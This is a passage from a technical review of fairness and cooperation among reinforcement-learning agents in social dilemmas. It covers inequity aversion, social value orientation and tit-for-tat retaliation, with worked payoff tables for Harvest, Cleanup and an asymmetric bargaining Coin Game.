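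In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind could police the other four. Suppose two agents have smoothed rewards of 10 and 4. If α is 5, the value in the paper's best results, the agent that is behind loses 30 at every step. It can fine the other agent, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the other's. The smoothed rewards are then 3 and −40, and its penalty for being behind disappears. The fine also teaches the other agent not to over-pick, because it comes when and where the over-picking happens. A dislike of being ahead gives a less useful learning signal in this game, since who is ahead depends on a layout of apples that changes quickly.

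With this policing, the agents ate many more apples and kept the orchard alive for longer, but they lost much of the gain to fines. Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient and note that people in laboratory experiments also lose a lot to punishment.

The same preferences can leave the total unchanged or lower it when there is no dilemma. In three simpler games, two agents were in separate rooms and one could press a button. Selfish agents had no reason to press it and did not.

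| Game | What the button does | Which agents pressed it | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | Adds apples to the poorer agent's room, at no cost to the richer agent | Those that disliked being ahead | Rises |
| Dictate | Moves the richer agent's uneaten apples to the other room | Those that disliked being ahead | None |
| Take | Removes the richer agent's uneaten apples | Those that disliked being behind | Falls |

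The Take game is a pure case of levelling down, since the poorer agent gains no apples by pressing the button.

### Why the timing of the penalty matters

An agent that over-picks in Harvest gains immediately, but the harm may come hundreds of steps later, after five agents have taken many other actions. A learning algorithm has trouble connecting the harm to the over-picking, a difficulty known as temporal credit assignment. The penalty for inequality arrives within a few steps of the action that caused it, so it gives the agent an earlier signal that over-picking is harmful.

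Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the penalty, and the benefit disappeared in both games. A delayed penalty still changes what each course of action is worth in the long run, so the result suggests much of the benefit came from the penalty's timing.

They also give a theoretical argument about short-term payoffs. Suppose that in the short run each cooperator gets c and each defector gets d, where d is larger. In a large group where a share s of the agents cooperate, the average payoff is d − (d − c)s. A defector is therefore ahead of the average by (d − c)s. If it dislikes being ahead with weight β, its payoff becomes

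d − β(d − c)s

Cooperators are never ahead, so they still get c. Cooperating is better in the short run whenever βs is greater than 1.

A dislike of being behind lowers cooperators' own payoff and leads them to fine others, because they are behind the average by (d − c)(1 − s). Suppose each cooperator loses k times this shortfall and each defector loses K times the shortfall in fines, with K larger than k. Cooperating is then better whenever (K − k)(1 − s) is greater than 1.

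The table shows both cases for c = 1 and d = 3, with β = 2, k = 1 and K = 3.

| Share cooperating | Dislike of being ahead: cooperator | Dislike of being ahead: defector | Dislike of being behind, with fines: cooperator | Dislike of being behind, with fines: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | **3** | **−1** | −3 |
| 1/4 | 1 | **2** | **−0.5** | −1.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | **1** | 0 | 0.5 | **1.5** |
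| 1 | **1** | −1 | 1 | **3** |

Agents that dislike being ahead gain from cooperating only once more than half the group cooperates. This suits Cleanup, where agents have to learn some cleaning before anyone can eat. If agents instead dislike being behind, they gain from cooperating when few others do, and about half the group ends up cooperating. This suits Harvest, where agents start by learning to grab apples.

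The argument about fines assumes that they fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. In Harvest, staying away from a policing agent may itself be a form of cooperation. Policing agents also have reason not to fine each other, because the agent they fine might fine them in return.

The argument about being ahead requires a β above 1, because s cannot exceed 1. Fehr and Schmidt thought such a strong dislike very implausible in people. The Prisoner's Dilemma required only 1/3 because a lone defector gains 1 but ends up 3 ahead, whereas here the gain and the lead are equal. The best results came with a β of only 0.05, but smoothed rewards penalise the same lead repeatedly. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 and memory factor of 0.97, a β of 0.05 adds up to about 1.26 over time. An agent ahead of everyone would then lose more from the penalty than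 it gains from eating another apple, so a penalty strong enough to stop free riding can also stop agents from eating.

### Social value orientation

Another approach gives each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took this idea, called social value orientation, from social psychology. They express the division as an angle:

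θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent's reward is 4 and the others average 1, the angle is about 14°. If all rewards are equal, it is 45°. The agent receives its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the difference between the actual angle and its target angle. A target of 0° makes the agent selfish, 45° makes it prefer an equal split, and 90° makes it prefer that everything go to the others.

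McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations, every agent had the same target; in others, targets varied around an average. The equality measure is 1 when all rewards are equal.

| Targets in the population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
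|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | **0.97** | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | **1,553** | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | **1,939** | **0.87** |

Agents that aimed for an equal split hardly raised the total in Cleanup, since shares can be equal even when they are all small. The comparison may be unfair to these agents, because McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by testing populations of pure altruists.

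The altruists produced large totals that went to very few agents. Most cleaned or held back, which brought them close to their target, while a few ate the apples. The mixed populations with an average target of 75° did much better in Cleanup, and McKee and colleagues credit the variety of targets. But they trained no population with every agent's target at 75°, so the average target could explain the result just as well. At 45°, where they trained both mixed and uniform populations, mixing made little difference.

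Social value orientation is still in use. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, include it among the baseline methods in their suite of social dilemmas. The name also covers a simpler formula, which *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) uses:

own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ

This version contains no preference for equality. With two agents and an angle of 45°, it is simply the total multiplied by about 0.71.

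### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues use the curved function described earlier to account for both the total return, which an equal-split target leaves open, and its distribution, which pure altruism leaves open. In this function, α is the weight on an agent's own return, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. Their paper appeared online in July 2026 in the format of a 2022 conference, and its comparison methods are correspondingly old.

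The experiment used pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The balance of cleaning is 1 if both agents clean equally and 0 if one does all the cleaning.

| What each agent maximises | Total reward per 1,000 steps | Equality of rewards | Balance of cleaning | Reward per unit of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
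| Altruism and fairness (α = 0.3, ρ = 0.2) | **310** | **0.77** | **0.74** | **1.03** |
| Average reward of the pair | 180 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Own reward | 120 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Pairs trained on their average reward cleaned nearly as much as pairs trained on the combined objective, but one agent did all the cleaning and their total reward was 42 percent lower. Under the combined objective, both agents cleaned in nine out of ten runs, and each unit of cleaning yielded more reward. Fairness raised the total here partly because cleaning was more effective when both agents did it.

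In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues separately varied the agents' altruism, meaning the weight on the other agent's return, and their preference for equality. More altruism led to more cleaning, although an extreme weight made both the rewards and the cleaning very unequal. A stronger preference for equality spread the cleaning more evenly but had no significant effect on how much the agents cleaned.

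In Harvest, the combined objective gave a total of 720 per 1,000 steps, compared with 580 for average reward, 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity aversion. These figures come from a single random seed. Every method produced an equality score of at least 0.88, so there was little inequality to correct.

The low scores for inequity aversion are weak evidence against it. Wei and colleagues searched for good values of their own parameters but report no search for inequity aversion's weights on being ahead and behind. Their Harvest test also had only two agents, so it is a poor test of whether one agent can police a group.

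### Results with a newer learning algorithm

In October 2026, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose reported a stronger test in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They rebuilt the agent of Hughes and colleagues with PPO, a more recent learning algorithm, and tuned the weights for each game and group size. They compared it with agents that add a share of the others' smoothed rewards to their own, a form of benevolence without concern for equality. The table gives the total in Cleanup, averaged over eight training runs.

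| What each agent maximises | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Lowest earner among 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 373 | 248 | 313 | 5 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 820 | 964 | 345 | 96 |
| Own reward plus a share of the others' | **1,010** | **1,530** | **2,609** | 0 |
| Inequity aversion with estimated rewards and look-ahead | 664 | 1,353 | 1,006 | **252** |

With three or five agents, inequity aversion again raised the total far above what selfish agents achieved, so the original result for Cleanup holds with a different algorithm. But simple benevolence raised the total further, by splitting the group into eaters and cleaners. Among five benevolent agents, the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports a similar split among four agents trained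 on a collective objective, in which one agent monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned.

In groups of seven, inequity-averse agents did little better than selfish ones. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because each agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind. That cannot explain the decline in Cleanup, where the weight they selected for being behind was zero with both three and seven agents.

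Consistent with the calculation above, agents with a strong penalty on being ahead stopped eating, and the group harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. Mohamed and colleagues think smoothed rewards partly explain this, because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. Hughes and colleagues had themselves listed the use of outcomes instead of predictions as a weakness.

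The last row of the table shows an attempt to correct this. Each agent estimates the others' rewards as what it would have earned in their place, plus an estimate of what they are about to earn. Each of the five agents ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The total was 12 percent below that of the benevolent agents, but the poorest agent received 252 instead of nothing.

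This look-ahead roughly doubled the total with five agents but made no clear difference with seven. The gain also depended on agents seeing the whole map. When they saw only a 15 × 15 window, as in the original experiments, agents with look-ahead and no memory harvested nothing, while inequity-averse agents without look-ahead collected 573.

The Harvest result did not recur in a version with seven agents. Selfish agents collected 211 in total and benevolent ones 657, though one agent took about 560 of that. Inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, a loss that only fines can produce. The average varied widely between runs, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 4,576. Mohamed and colleagues made all seven agents inequity-averse, so they did not test whether a single policing agent would have done better. Their result does show that policing can produce large losses when every agent is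 ready to fine the others.

### Equality as a source of information

Information about equality can raise the total even when no agent prefers equality. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked language models to write programs that control ten agents in Cleanup, then to improve the programs over three rounds. The instructions always told the models to maximise the average reward. After each round, the models received only that average in one condition, while in the other they also received four social measures, including equality and how late in the game agents were still collecting rewards.

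With the extra measures, the total earned by Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs rose 54 percent, from 1.79 to 2.75 per step, and equality rose from 0.13 to 0.54. The total for Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs rose from 1.14 to 1.37.

According to Gallego, this happens because a low reward in Cleanup can have two opposite causes. Apples stop growing if too few agents clean, but the group wastes effort if too many do, since each use of the cleaning beam carries a penalty of 1 in this version. The average reward can be the same in both cases. However, too little cleaning makes rewards end early, while too much creates inequality between cleaners and eaters, so the model can use the extra measures to work out which way to adjust. In a simpler game without this ambiguity, the extra measures made almost no difference to Gemini's total (4.59 compared with 4.58). Because the models saw all four measures together,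 the experiment cannot show how much the equality measure contributed by itself.

### Cooperators among free riders

In most of these experiments on Cleanup, the agents that did well together had the same objective or the same program. Hughes and colleagues stress that agents who dislike being ahead are easy to exploit. Such an agent has no reason to fine a free rider, so a selfish agent can eat the apples that others' cleaning provides, and the dislike therefore has to be widespread before it helps in Cleanup. They add that a designer must choose how many agents should have each dislike, which is harder when the game treats agents differently. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) examines such games, including a version of Harvest in which apples are worth more to some agents than to others.

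Current language models face the same problem when they cooperate with less cooperative partners. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules that players must discover over five trials. The researchers did not give the models a dislike of inequality. When five copies of the same model played as a team, nearly every model left the cleaning to fewer and fewer agents over the trials, and every team exhausted the orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest returns in both games and one of the most even distributions.

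Guo and colleagues then put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with four other models, including GPT-6 Sol. In Cleanup, it kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude's own return was far lower than when it played with copies of itself. The models that cleaned least gained the most from playing in the mixed team.

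In Harvest, one cooperative agent could not protect the orchard. Claude concluded in its notes that other agents mostly took the apples it left to regrow, and it stopped leaving them. The team exhausted the orchard as quickly as teams made up of any one of the other four models.

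## How can the weaker party take extra without retaliation?

Whether the weaker party can take extra without retaliation depends on how the other agent decides that its partner has defected. An agent that retaliates too readily may punish a partner for claiming a fair share, while one that never retaliates is easy to exploit, as Claude Opus 5.5 was in the mixed Cleanup team.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

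In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can protect itself with tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. This rule needs an action labelled "defect", and most environments have none. On a grid, a step to the left may lead to a player's own coin or to someone else's. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which instead measures how much the partner gains from an action.

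Before the game, the agent learns a cooperative policy for each player by maximising the sum of both players' rewards. It also learns a selfish policy for each by letting each player maximise its own reward. It then plays one game with an unknown partner. It starts by cooperating, and at every step it does the following:

1. It compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy prescribes for the partner.
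2. If the two differ, it simulates many continuations of the game from each action, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is the debit, an estimate of what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds the debit to a running total and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold T.
4. If the total exceeds T, it switches to its selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times the running total, where α is greater than 1.
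5. It then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the partner gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 in each round of mutual defection. Suppose T = 0, α = 1.5 and γ = 0.96. After one defection, the agent has to reduce its partner's payoff by more than 1.5. This takes two rounds of retaliation, in which the partner loses 1.96, discounted to the start of the retaliation. If T is 2.5 instead, the agent lets two defections pass and responds to the third with five rounds. A higher threshold prevents retaliation over small estimation errors but also lets the partner keep small gains.

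Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if the agent makes no errors, a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. The main condition is that the partner would lose more from permanent mutual defection than its largest one-step gain divided by the discount factor γ. The Prisoner's Dilemma easily meets this condition at γ = 0.96.

After retaliating, the agent cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. A partner that always defects can therefore exploit it each time it resumes cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α every time this happens.

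The method was tested in Coins, a game on a 5 × 5 board. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The combined score is highest when both players collect only their own colour. The next table compares four policies.

| Policy | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a defector, compared with mutual defection | Partner's gain from always cooperating instead of always defecting |
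|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | **68** | −58 | −41 |
| Always play selfishly | 2 | **0** | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | **33** |
| Retaliate forever after any deviation | 2 | **0** | −59 |

Only approximate Markov tit-for-tat made cooperation worthwhile for the partner. The last policy in the table detects defection from the partner's actions, so even a harmless departure from the expected route counts as a defection. Two copies of it did no better than two selfish agents. The results had the same pattern in a version of the video game Pong where the player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2.

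A partner that is still learning can also discover that it gains nothing by cheating. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a selfish learner in Coins learned to take every coin when paired with an agent that always cooperated. When paired with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, it learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and both players earned more. The researchers couldn't get the same experiment to work in Pong, where training was unstable.

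### What counts as a defection

The debit measures the partner's gain relative to the cooperative policy, so the same action can count as defection under one cooperative policy and be permitted under another. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their cooperative policy to maximize total payoff because their games were symmetric. They point out that a designer could use another objective, such as Fehr and Schmidt's utilities, without changing the rest of the algorithm.

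In *Normative Disagreement*, Stastny and colleagues generalize amTFT to amTFT(w), which can train the cooperative policy on any welfare function w. They describe the result as a norm made up of the policies that comply with it, a rule for detecting deviations, and the policies that punish them. The folk theorem allows many such norms in the same game, and what counts as a deviation depends on the norm.

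*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) gives an example from a variant of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for disarming. Two players border the same neutral province. In one equilibrium, the first player moves in, the second stays out, and everyone then disbands their units and gives no more orders except to punish a deviator. The other equilibrium is the same except that the second player gets the province. Both are Pareto-optimal, and each player prefers the one in which it gets the province. Whether a player is punished for moving into the province depends on which equilibrium is being played.

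Stastny and colleagues also changed how the agent retaliates. The original method switches to a selfish policy, which works in a social dilemma because mutual selfishness is bad for both players, but may not work in a bargaining problem. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, two selfish learners could settle on playing B together, and a threat to play B would not deter a partner who was supposed to play B anyway. They therefore train the retaliating policy to minimise the partner's reward. In this game, player 1 could then hold player 2 to an average reward of 2/3 by playing B with probability 2/3.

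An agent enforces the policy it has learned, which may not be the one its designer intended. Stastny and colleagues trained agents on total welfare in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, but some learned to play S together, for payoffs of (2, 2) instead of (4, 1). The researchers discarded those policies. A company that did not check for this could deploy an agent that enforces an equal split when the company had asked for the largest total.

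### Detecting defection while both agents learn

Clifton and Riché developed a related method, learning tit-for-tat, for agents that keep learning during the game and cannot see each other's policies. Because the partner is still learning, a bad move may be a mistake rather than a defection. To judge which it is, the agent fits two models to the partner's actions. One assumes the partner is learning to maximise total reward and explores at random to some unknown degree, while the other is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. At the end of each 20-step episode, the agent repeatedly resamples its records of how well each model predicted the partner's actions. With a cutoff of q = 0.95, it infers a defection if the flexible model predicted better in at least about 95 percent of the resamples. With a cutoff of 0.55, a small majority is enough, so the agent retaliates more readily. Retaliation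 lasts one episode, and the agent announces it so that a partner using the same method does not retaliate in turn.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, these agents converged to cooperation both with each other and with an exploiter that simulated the test and defected whenever it expected to pass. Exploitation worked somewhat better in short games. Clifton and Riché worked out which cutoffs and agents two principals would choose for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 4,000 steps. In equilibrium, the average payoffs were −1.23 and −1.08, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

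Because this test is based on actions instead of gains, it can classify a harmless choice as a defection. In Coins there are often several equally short paths to a coin, and a tiny difference in their estimated values can make one path look much more likely than the others. Clifton and Riché prevent this by treating actions with nearly equal values as equally good. In their experiments, cooperation means maximising the total, so if the weaker party sometimes took extra to make the division fairer, its actions would fit the cooperative model worse and could lead to retaliation.

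### The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game

To study retaliation and fairness together, Stastny and colleagues designed a game that is both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid on which two coins appear at the same time:

- The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together. Both gain, but one of them gains more.
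- Only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin, and that player does so alone.

Total welfare is highest if the players always collect the Cooperation coin. According to Stastny and colleagues, a welfare function that also values equality favours a different equilibrium, in which the player who gains less from the Cooperation coin may take the Disagreement coin "from time to time without retaliation". They say this follows from the game's design, since players can mix the two coins in any proportion over its many steps.

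Each player can also retaliate by waiting instead of picking up its own Disagreement coin. This can prevent both players from collecting anything, so perfect retaliation leaves both with 0.

Players are still tempted to defect despite the asymmetry. *Fairness over Equality* confirms this for two asymmetric versions of the original Coins, one with unequal coin rewards and one in which the two kinds of coin appear at different rates. In both, each type of player earned more by defecting than by cooperating.

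Agents can reach a fairly equal division in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game without an explicit welfare function. When Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA, most runs ended near the egalitarian outcome, excluding those in which neither agent learned to collect coins.

### How often may the weaker party take?

The payoffs in this example are illustrative, not the game's actual coin values, and list player 1 first. Suppose collecting the Cooperation coin gives (4, 1). If player 2 takes the Disagreement coin alone, the payoffs are (0, 3). If neither coin is collected, both players get 0. The example leaves out player 1's own Disagreement coins.

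Each taking gains player 2 an extra 2 and costs player 1 4. If player 2 takes in a share p of the rounds, the average payoffs are

(4 − 4p, 1 + 2p)

The total is 5 − 2p. Player 1 is ahead by 3 − 6p until p reaches 1/2, and player 2 is ahead after that.

| Share of rounds with a taking | Average payoffs | Total | Gap | Score with b = 0.2 | Score with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | **5** | 3 | **4.4** | 3.5 |
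| 1/4 | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| 1/2 | (2, 2) | 4 | **0** | 4 | **4** |
| 3/4 | (1, 2.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.75 |
| 1 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Up to p = 1/2, the inequity-averse score is

5 − 3b + p(6b − 2)

so more takings raise the score if b is above 1/3 and lower it if b is below 1/3. Beyond one half, every further taking lowers both the total and the equality of the payoffs. No positive inequity weight can justify it, and the taking is a defection again.

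This threshold of 1/3 depends on how wasteful a taking is. If a taking gave payoffs of (0, 1), player 2 would gain nothing extra, and only a value of b above 1 would favour the taking.

The four standard welfare functions also give player 2 different entitlements. The table uses (0, 0) as the disagreement point.

| Welfare function | Share of rounds in which player 2 may take | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
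| Utilitarian | 0 | (4, 1) |
| Nash | 1/4 | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/5 | (2.4, 1.8) |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 | (2, 2) |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules agreed in Bach or Stravinsky but differ in this game because player 2 can now get as much as 3. If player 2 takes in two rounds out of five, an agent has grounds to retaliate if it was trained on total or Nash welfare, but not if it was trained on either of the other two welfare functions.

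The threat of retaliation matters more here than it did in Bach or Stravinsky. Without it, player 2 would take in every round, since it gets 3 by taking and 1 by cooperating. The length of retaliation needed also depends on the norm. Suppose the threshold T is 0, α is 1.5 and γ is 0.96, and player 2 takes once when the norm requires cooperation. Player 2 gains 2, so player 1 has to reduce its payoff by more than 3.

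- If the norm allows no takings, each blocked round costs player 2 only 1, so player 1 has to block four rounds. Player 1 loses about 15 by doing so.
- If the players were supposed to alternate, the next two rounds would have given player 2 rewards of 3 and 1. Blocking both is enough, and player 1 loses only about 4.

A more equal norm gives player 2 more to lose, so player 1 gives up less to enforce it. But when nobody breaks the norm, player 1 earns an average of 2 instead of 4, so it would benefit from the more equal norm only if violations were frequent.

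Both the entitlement and the debit depend on knowing the other player's rewards, which Stastny and colleagues assume the agents know during training and during the game. If player 1 didn't know player 2's rewards, player 2 could claim more by appearing worse off. For example, if player 2 convinced player 1 that the Cooperation coin was worth 0 to player 2 instead of 1, the payoffs would seem equal when player 2 takes in four rounds out of seven. Player 2 would actually average about 2.14 and player 1 about 1.71.

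### Why turn-taking needs memory

The scores above use average payoffs, but Stastny and colleagues train on the gap in smoothed rewards. With smoothed rewards, how much taking extra improves the score depends on the memory factor δ.

If player 2 never takes, player 1 gets 3 more than player 2 in every round. The gap in smoothed rewards levels off where the amount that fades equals the amount that comes in, at

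3 / (1 − δ)

If the players strictly alternate between cooperation and a taking, the difference in rewards is 3 in player 1's favour in one round and 3 in player 2's favour in the next. The gap keeps changing sign, and its size settles at x = 3 − δx, or

3 / (1 + δ)

The last column of the next table gives the smallest penalty weight β at which alternating scores higher than never taking. This threshold comes from comparing the long-run scores per round, which are 4 − 3β/(1 + δ) for alternating and 5 − 3β/(1 − δ) for never taking.

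| Memory factor δ | Lasting gap with no takings | Lasting gap with alternation | β needed to favour alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | No β is enough |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 1.58 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 1.51 | 0.003 |

If the welfare function has no memory of earlier rounds, the gap is 3 in every round, whoever is ahead, and taking turns does not reduce the measured inequality. Alternating only lowers the total, so even a very large penalty on inequality gives player 2 no right to the Disagreement coin.

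The players can also use memory to tell whose turn it is. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the norm is that player 2 may take whenever player 1's smoothed reward is higher.

| Round | What the players do | Rewards | Smoothed rewards | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | Player 1 by 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 takes | (0, 3) | (3.6, 3.9) | Player 2 by 0.3 |
| 3 | Cooperate | (4, 1) | (7.24, 4.51) | Player 1 by 2.73 |
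| 4 | Player 2 takes | (0, 3) | (6.52, 7.06) | Player 2 by 0.54 |

If both players can see the rewards, each can work out the third and fourth steps without communicating. If player 2 took again in round 3, its lead would grow from 0.3 to 3.27, and player 1 could treat this as a defection.

Under the smoothed penalty, other patterns can score higher than strict alternation. With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.04, strict alternation scores about 3.94 per round, compared with 3.80 for no takings. Repeating the sequence cooperate, cooperate, take, cooperate, take scores 3.96, because it produces a larger total than alternation and keeps player 1 slightly ahead.

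The memory factor also limits how much past inequality the weaker party can make up for. Suppose player 2 has gone 100 rounds without taking. Player 1 has received 300 more in total, and player 2 would need 100 takings to equalise their lifetime rewards. But with δ = 0.9, the gap in smoothed rewards is only 30, so seven takings in a row put player 2 slightly ahead, after which the norm again requires cooperation. Fading memory therefore protects player 1 from a very large claim, but it also prevents player 2 from recovering most of what it missed.

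The retaliating agent needs a memory of its partner's past behavior, which the current screen in Coins and Pong does not show. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a policy based on the screen alone therefore cannot maintain cooperation. Their agent keeps a running debit of how much the partner has gained by deviating from the cooperative policy, whereas the smoothed rewards record who has recently received more. If player 2 takes once after 20 rounds of cooperation, its smoothed reward is still about 21 below player 1's, but an agent trained on the total adds 2 to the debit and may retaliate against a partner that is far behind.

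### When a fair taking still leads to retaliation

In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues found that amTFT(w) agents treated some of their partners' actions as defections and retaliated, although the partners were trying to maximise an impartial welfare function. This may happen because the two agents have different welfare functions. The debit used to detect defections can also wrongly count against a partner that follows the same norm with slightly different timing.

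Suppose the norm is to alternate, and player 2 takes its turn one round early, then cooperates in the next. It gets 3 and 1 instead of 1 and 3, for a discounted gain of only 2 − 0.96 × 2 = 0.08. A debit calculated by simulating the following rounds would be about that size, provided the cooperative policy prescribes cooperation in the round after the early turn.

Stastny and colleagues calculate the debit more simply by comparing the partner's reward at the current step with what it would have received for the cooperative action. In their experiments, long simulations made the debit so noisy that agents detected defections that had not happened. The simpler debit is less noisy, but it counts the early taking as a gain of 2. If the cooperative policy then requires player 2 to cooperate in the next round, doing so does not reduce the running total, so the agent would treat taking early as seriously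 as taking extra.

A higher threshold T would let some of these takings go unpunished, but it wouldn't entitle the weaker party to them. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the running total doesn't decrease over time. If T is 5 and each taking adds 2, the third one triggers retaliation even if hundreds of cooperative rounds separate them. The threshold also gives both players the same leeway, so the advantaged party can use it to take more. If the norm itself includes takings by the weaker party, those made when the norm allows add nothing to the total, however often they happen.

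### Tolerated theft

A party may also let another take something because defending it would leave them worse off than losing it. In 1984 the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed this kind of explanation for food sharing, which he called "tolerated theft". Someone with a large carcass gains little from the last few portions, while a hungry rival would gain a lot from them and so has more reason to fight. The owner does better to give up those portions than to defend them, whether or not either party thinks the division is fair.

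The same reasoning applies to player 1 in the illustration. If the norm allows no takings, player 1 loses 4 from one taking and about 15 from retaliating for four rounds. A player that considered only this incident would not retaliate. Retaliation would be worthwhile only if it prevented about four more takings. An agent running approximate Markov tit-for-tat retaliates once the debit exceeds the threshold, however much its own principal loses by it.

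Tolerated theft can lead to a fairly equal division, since the hungrier party usually has more to gain from a fight. But the result depends on what each side can defend, so an advantaged party that is hard to stop could take extra and increase the inequality. Under an inequity-averse norm, only the party that is behind can claim extra, and only until the payoffs are equal.

An experimenter could distinguish the two by reducing the reward player 1 loses when it retaliates, while leaving the coin values unchanged. If player 1 had tolerated the taking only to avoid that loss, it would start to retaliate and player 2 would take less. If both agents followed a norm that lets player 2 take in half the rounds, player 2 would still do so.

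## What happens when one agent maximises the total and the other dislikes inequality?

An entitlement to take extra helps the weaker party only if the other agent recognises it. Agents trained separately may follow different welfare functions, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. In their experiments, this disagreement can leave both agents with nothing, even though each is trying to reach an outcome that is good for the two together.

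### Agents that never meet

In the simplest test, from a March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues trained agents on asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where meeting at B gives payoffs of (4, 1) and meeting at S gives (2, 2). The agents used the version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat that accepts any welfare function. Each episode lasted 100 rounds, and the table shows average payoffs over 40 training runs. An agent meets the partner it trained with in self-play and a partner from a different run in cross-play.

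| Pair | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | (3.97, 1.01) | (3.87, 0.97) |
| Both inequity-averse | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| One of each | No such pair | (0.00, 0.00) |

In the mixed pair, the utilitarian agent keeps going to B and the inequity-averse agent keeps going to S, so both get nothing whichever player has which welfare function. If player 1 is the utilitarian, each agent insists on the concert its own principal prefers, which looks like ordinary stubbornness. But if player 1 is inequity-averse and player 2 is utilitarian, each agent insists on the concert that is better for the other agent's principal.

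Approximate Markov tit-for-tat retaliates only when a partner gains by deviating. A partner who goes to the wrong concert gains nothing, so the agent does not retaliate, and it has no other way to respond to this failure.

The agents' preferred outcomes differ by only 1 in total welfare, but failing to coordinate lowers it by 4 or 5. Different welfare functions cause this failure only if they select different outcomes. An agent with an inequity weight b of 0.2 also prefers B, so it would coordinate with a utilitarian on B in every round. Agents with weights of 0.5 and 0.9 would coordinate on S.

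For the later paper, Stastny and colleagues discarded the utilitarian pairs that had settled on S. Agents from those pairs would have coordinated with inequity-averse partners on S but failed to coordinate with utilitarians that had settled on B. Discarding them therefore makes utilitarians look more compatible with each other, and less compatible with inequity-averse agents, than they would be if principals deployed whatever training produced.

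### The same failure without a welfare function

LOLA agents, which take into account how their own updates will change what their partner learns, also fail in cross-play, although they have no welfare function. If each policy has a single adjustable number, θ₁ or θ₂, player 1 changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the direct effect of changing θ₁ on player 1's value. In the second term, the middle factor measures how a change in player 2's policy affects player 1's value, and the last factor measures how a change in θ₁ alters the direction in which player 2 will learn. The constant η is the assumed size of player 2's learning step.

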